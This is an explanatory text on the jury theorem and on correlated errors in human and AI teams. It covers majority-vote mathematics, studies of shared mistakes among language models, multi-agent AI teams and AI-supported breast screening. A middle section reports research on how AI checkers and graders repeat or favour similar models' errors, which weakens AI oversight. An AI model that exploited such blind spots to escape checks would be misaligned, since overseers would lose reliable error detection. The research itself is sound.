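When team members vote independently between two options and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right rises towards 100% as more voters join if *p* is above one half, and falls towards zero if *p* is below one half. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right 65% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time. With 11 voters, the majority is right 75% of the time when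 *p* is 60% and 25% of the time when *p* is 40%.

Judges who are right 40% of the time can still gain from voting when there are more than two options. Suppose there are three options, wrong votes split evenly between the two wrong ones, and the voters break ties at random. Three voters are then right 42% of the time. If every wrong vote goes to the same tempting option, their accuracy falls to 35%.

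Voting can also waste a good member. If two people who are each right 60% of the time vote with a machine that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right only 74% of the time. The people change the machine's answer only when both reject it, so they improve on a machine with accuracy $a_M$ only if

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 > \frac{a_M}{1-a_M}.$$

For people at 60%, the machine's accuracy must be below 69%.

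### How shared errors limit the gain

Every voter in the next table is right 60% of the time. In the third column, the same half of the cases is hard for all voters, and each voter is wrong on 70% of those and 10% of the others. In the last column, every voter is wrong on the same fifth of the cases, as might happen with perfect look-alikes, and each is wrong on 25% of the rest. Within each kind of case, the voters' errors are independent.

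| Voters | Fully independent errors | Half of the cases hard | A fifth of the cases fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 59% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 54% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 80% |

With very many voters, the majority gives whichever answer a single voter would usually give on that case. Accuracy therefore can't rise above 80% in the last column, and in the third column it falls to 50%, because extra voters make a wrong majority more likely on the hard half of the cases.

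In both columns, any two voters are wrong together on 25% of cases. The covariance formula gives that rate for a pair, but it isn't enough to predict how a larger team will vote. The team's vote also depends on how many cases mislead most of its members, as the question about Australia's capital does.

### Mistakes that AI models share

A second AI model is often the cheapest member to add, and one from a different company might make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both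 got wrong.

When two models both got a question on Helm wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected at random. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

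More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the paper's regression, two Helm models from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss if both have average accuracy, and on about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points on Helm and 7 on the other leaderboard.

The measure shows what happens when both models err, but not how often they do. It may also exaggerate shared misconceptions. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and if the answer key is mistaken, good models will agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

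Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure, which compares how often two models agree ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. If two judges are each right on 60% of yes/no questions and both find the same half of the questions hard, they agree on 70% of cases. Independent judges with the same accuracy would agree on 52%, so κ is 0.375. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

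Among 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased κ only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Both studies date from 2025 and used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how much 2026 models overlap when they write longer answers.

### Using one model to check another

Suppose one model checks another, each is right on 80% of four-option questions, and a person looks only at the questions where they differ. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, the checking model would repeat about 7% of the other's errors. If it instead errs on half of the questions that the other gets wrong and, as on Helm, chooses the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the other's errors, so the person does not see them.

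Developers also use models to grade other models' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that each grading model overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism towards similar models when nine models graded the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. A grader's scores correlated with κ, the measure of similarity, at 0.84 on average. When the researchers controlled for the graded model's accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model from Alibaba accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions,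 at 51% against 41%.

A second model is still useful, since it exposes 70% of the errors in the example above. But an operator who treats the two models' agreement as independent confirmation commits correlation neglect, even if the models come from different companies. To learn how often the models make the same errors, the operator's institution would have to test both on the same cases with known answers.

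### Several operators with the same machine

People who would make different mistakes alone can make the same ones after consulting the same machine. For example, each of the mushroom pickers described earlier misjudges 40% of mushrooms alone. With an app that is right 60% of the time, each misjudges 20% of the mushrooms the app gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong.

Without the app, two independent pickers are both wrong on 16% of mushrooms. With it, they are both wrong on 16.8% (0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.6²). The app makes each picker more accurate but makes the second picker a worse safeguard. When the app is wrong and the first picker misses the mistake, a second picker who has seen the app's answer also misses it 60% of the time, compared with 40% for one who hasn't seen it.

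The effect grows when more pickers vote. The last column below gives each picker a separate app, equally accurate but with independent errors.

| Pickers voting | No app | Same app | Separate apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| 11 | 75% | 69% | 83% |
| 101 | 98% | 61% | Over 99% |

A single picker or a team of three does better with the shared app, but a team of eleven does better without it. In a very large group, most members are right when the app is right and wrong when it is wrong, so the majority vote is only as accurate as the app, at 60%. Giving each picker a separate app would avoid this, but real apps may share errors, as language models do.

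Experiments in which people consult one machine and then pool their judgements are hard to find. The breast-screening experiment by Alberdi and colleagues comes close, because all 20 readers in one group saw the same program's marks. All 20 missed two cancers that some readers without the marks found, so adding readers from that group to a team would not have caught these cancers.

The recall rates for unmarked cancers, 21% with the program's output and 46% without it, suggest a similar loss for pairs of readers. If two readers judge separately and either can call a woman back, at most 38% of these cancers would lead to a recall with the output and 71% without it. These are upper limits because some cancers are hard for any reader to detect. As with single readers, the program may not have caused the whole gap.

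Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a related problem in hiring, with firms in place of operators. Each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If every firm used the same model, three quarters of the applicants would get no interviews. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got none, compared with 0.3% if the rankings themselves were random. That comparison exaggerates the harm, since competent recruiters would also reject some of the same unsuitable applicants. No people made decisions in the simulation, so it measures how similar the models' rankings were but not how much recruiters would correct them.

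An institution that wants a useful second opinion should ask someone who hasn't seen the machine's answer. That person works without the machine's help, but this matters less if their main job is to catch its mistakes.

### Teams made only of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used nine models from three companies to compare single agents with teams of agents on six sets of tasks, with no human participants.

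In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinating agent assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Hybrid teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less. The table shows success rates on five of the six sets, some of them calculated from reported relative changes.

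| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| Software repair | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Single agents were weak at both financial analysis and web research, but only financial analysis gained much from a team. Financial analysis divides into parts, such as company filings and regulatory news, which agents can study at the same time. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the teams used up their budget on messages and unnecessary subtasks. On the sixth set of tasks, which involved work at a computer's command line, a coordinator lowered success from 34% to 28%. A single agent's weakness is therefore a poor reason to build a team unless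 the task can be split.

In the study's most dramatic figures, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The researchers estimated these figures from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not as ratios of failure rates. Averaged over all tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0% and centralised teams 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and centralised teams about equally often. The amplification figures did not significantly predict success once the researchers had allowed for other features of the teams.

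Teams that checked their work, through a coordinator or a debate, made on average 23% fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made about 5% more. Yet the teams that checked their work completed hardly any more tasks overall, perhaps because checking used up resources that the agents needed for the work itself. The independent teams are a poor test of the jury theorem, since their members never voted.

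Kim, Gu and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. They treat this as a tendency because the statistical evidence weakens when they allow for similarities between results on the same set of tasks. Mixing strong and weak models brought no reliable gain. In a small test on web research, centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 points below teams of only the strong model, while decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points above them.

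Performance did not keep improving as teams grew, and with one of the weaker models it peaked at seven agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that computing use per agent in application development was lowest at about eight agents, but this does not measure errors.

In a mixed team, someone would still have to judge the agents' output. An operator who sees only the final answer is in the same position as an operator working with a single machine. The agents' agreement adds little reassurance if they all run on the same model.

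### A formal model of larger teams

With three or more members, the order in which they combine their judgements can change the result. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) represents each procedure for combining judgements as a tree that joins two at a time. In a fixed sequence, three members can combine their judgements in two ways, and four members can do so in five ways.

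Suppose an expert values a house at $700,000, an assistant at $600,000 and a machine at $800,000, and the estimates are combined two at a time by averaging. If the expert and the assistant confer before they consult the machine, the result is $725,000. If the assistant consults the machine first and then takes their joint estimate to the expert, the result is $700,000. The results differ because the last estimate added gets half the weight.

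A team can correct for this by changing the weights. If the assistant and the machine confer first, the team can still arrive at $725,000 by giving the assistant one third of the weight in that pair's estimate and the expert one quarter of the weight in the final one. Ferrario proves that suitable weights always exist when each step is a weighted average that gives both sides some weight. The order therefore matters mainly when people use fixed or habitual weights.

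His standard for success is stricter than synergy. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the loss of member *j* on case *i*, a team of *N* members judging *n* cases succeeds only when

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{1\le j\le N}\ell_{ij}\;-\;L_{\text{team}} > 0.$$

Synergy requires a team to beat the member who is best on average. A stricter standard requires it to beat whichever member does best on each case. A team that always picks one of its members' answers can't meet this stricter standard, because its pick can't be better than the best member's answer. Averaging can't meet it either when members state probabilities on a yes/no question, since at least one member is at least as close to the truth as the average. Averaging numerical estimates can meet it, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

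To give accurate probabilities, a team must sometimes be more confident than any of its members. If two members each say 70% from independent evidence, and yes and no are equally common, the right joint answer is 84%. Ferrario describes a rule that can produce this result by moving the average further from 50%. But if both members relied on the same photograph, 84% is too confident. In his simulations, a few mistakes exaggerated by the rule could outweigh many gains.

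The standard is useful for finding right answers that a team had and then discarded. It is less useful for deciding whether to add a member, because each new member makes the standard harder to meet. Among 11 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, at least one is almost always right. Their majority vote is right 75% of the time, much more often than any single voter, but it still fails to meet the standard. The model is mathematical, and Ferrario has not tested it on real teams.

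### Double reading in Swedish breast screening

Breast screening shows what AI can add to an already competent team. In MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or the usual two would read it. The system also marked suspicious findings for them, according to Lund University. It replaced the second reader for some women and assisted both readers for others.

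Besides finding more cancers, the AI-supported procedure reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But it could still miss more of the dangerous cancers, so *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

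HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading. Nearly 106,000 women were split equally between the groups, so these rates amount to about 82 and 93 cases. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse than standard reading, and it did. The AI group also had fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the two years after screening, according to ecancer.

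According to the medical reference service epocrates, standard reading detected 73.8% of the cancers, significantly less than the AI-supported procedure, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The rates of detected and interval cancers imply that the AI-supported procedure detected about 80%. It found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have come to light within two years without AI. Some may have become dangerous later, but others might never have caused harm, so the improvement should be interpreted with some caution.

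A hospital with a weak AI system could not expect the same result, because the procedure relies on the risk score to decide which patients need a second reader. If one radiologist misses 30% of cancers and two together miss 20%, sending 10% of cancers to a single reader instead of two lowers detection by 1 percentage point, and sending 40% lowers it by 4 points. The system would probably also leave many of those cancers unmarked, so the single reader would get no help with them and might take the missing marks as reassurance.
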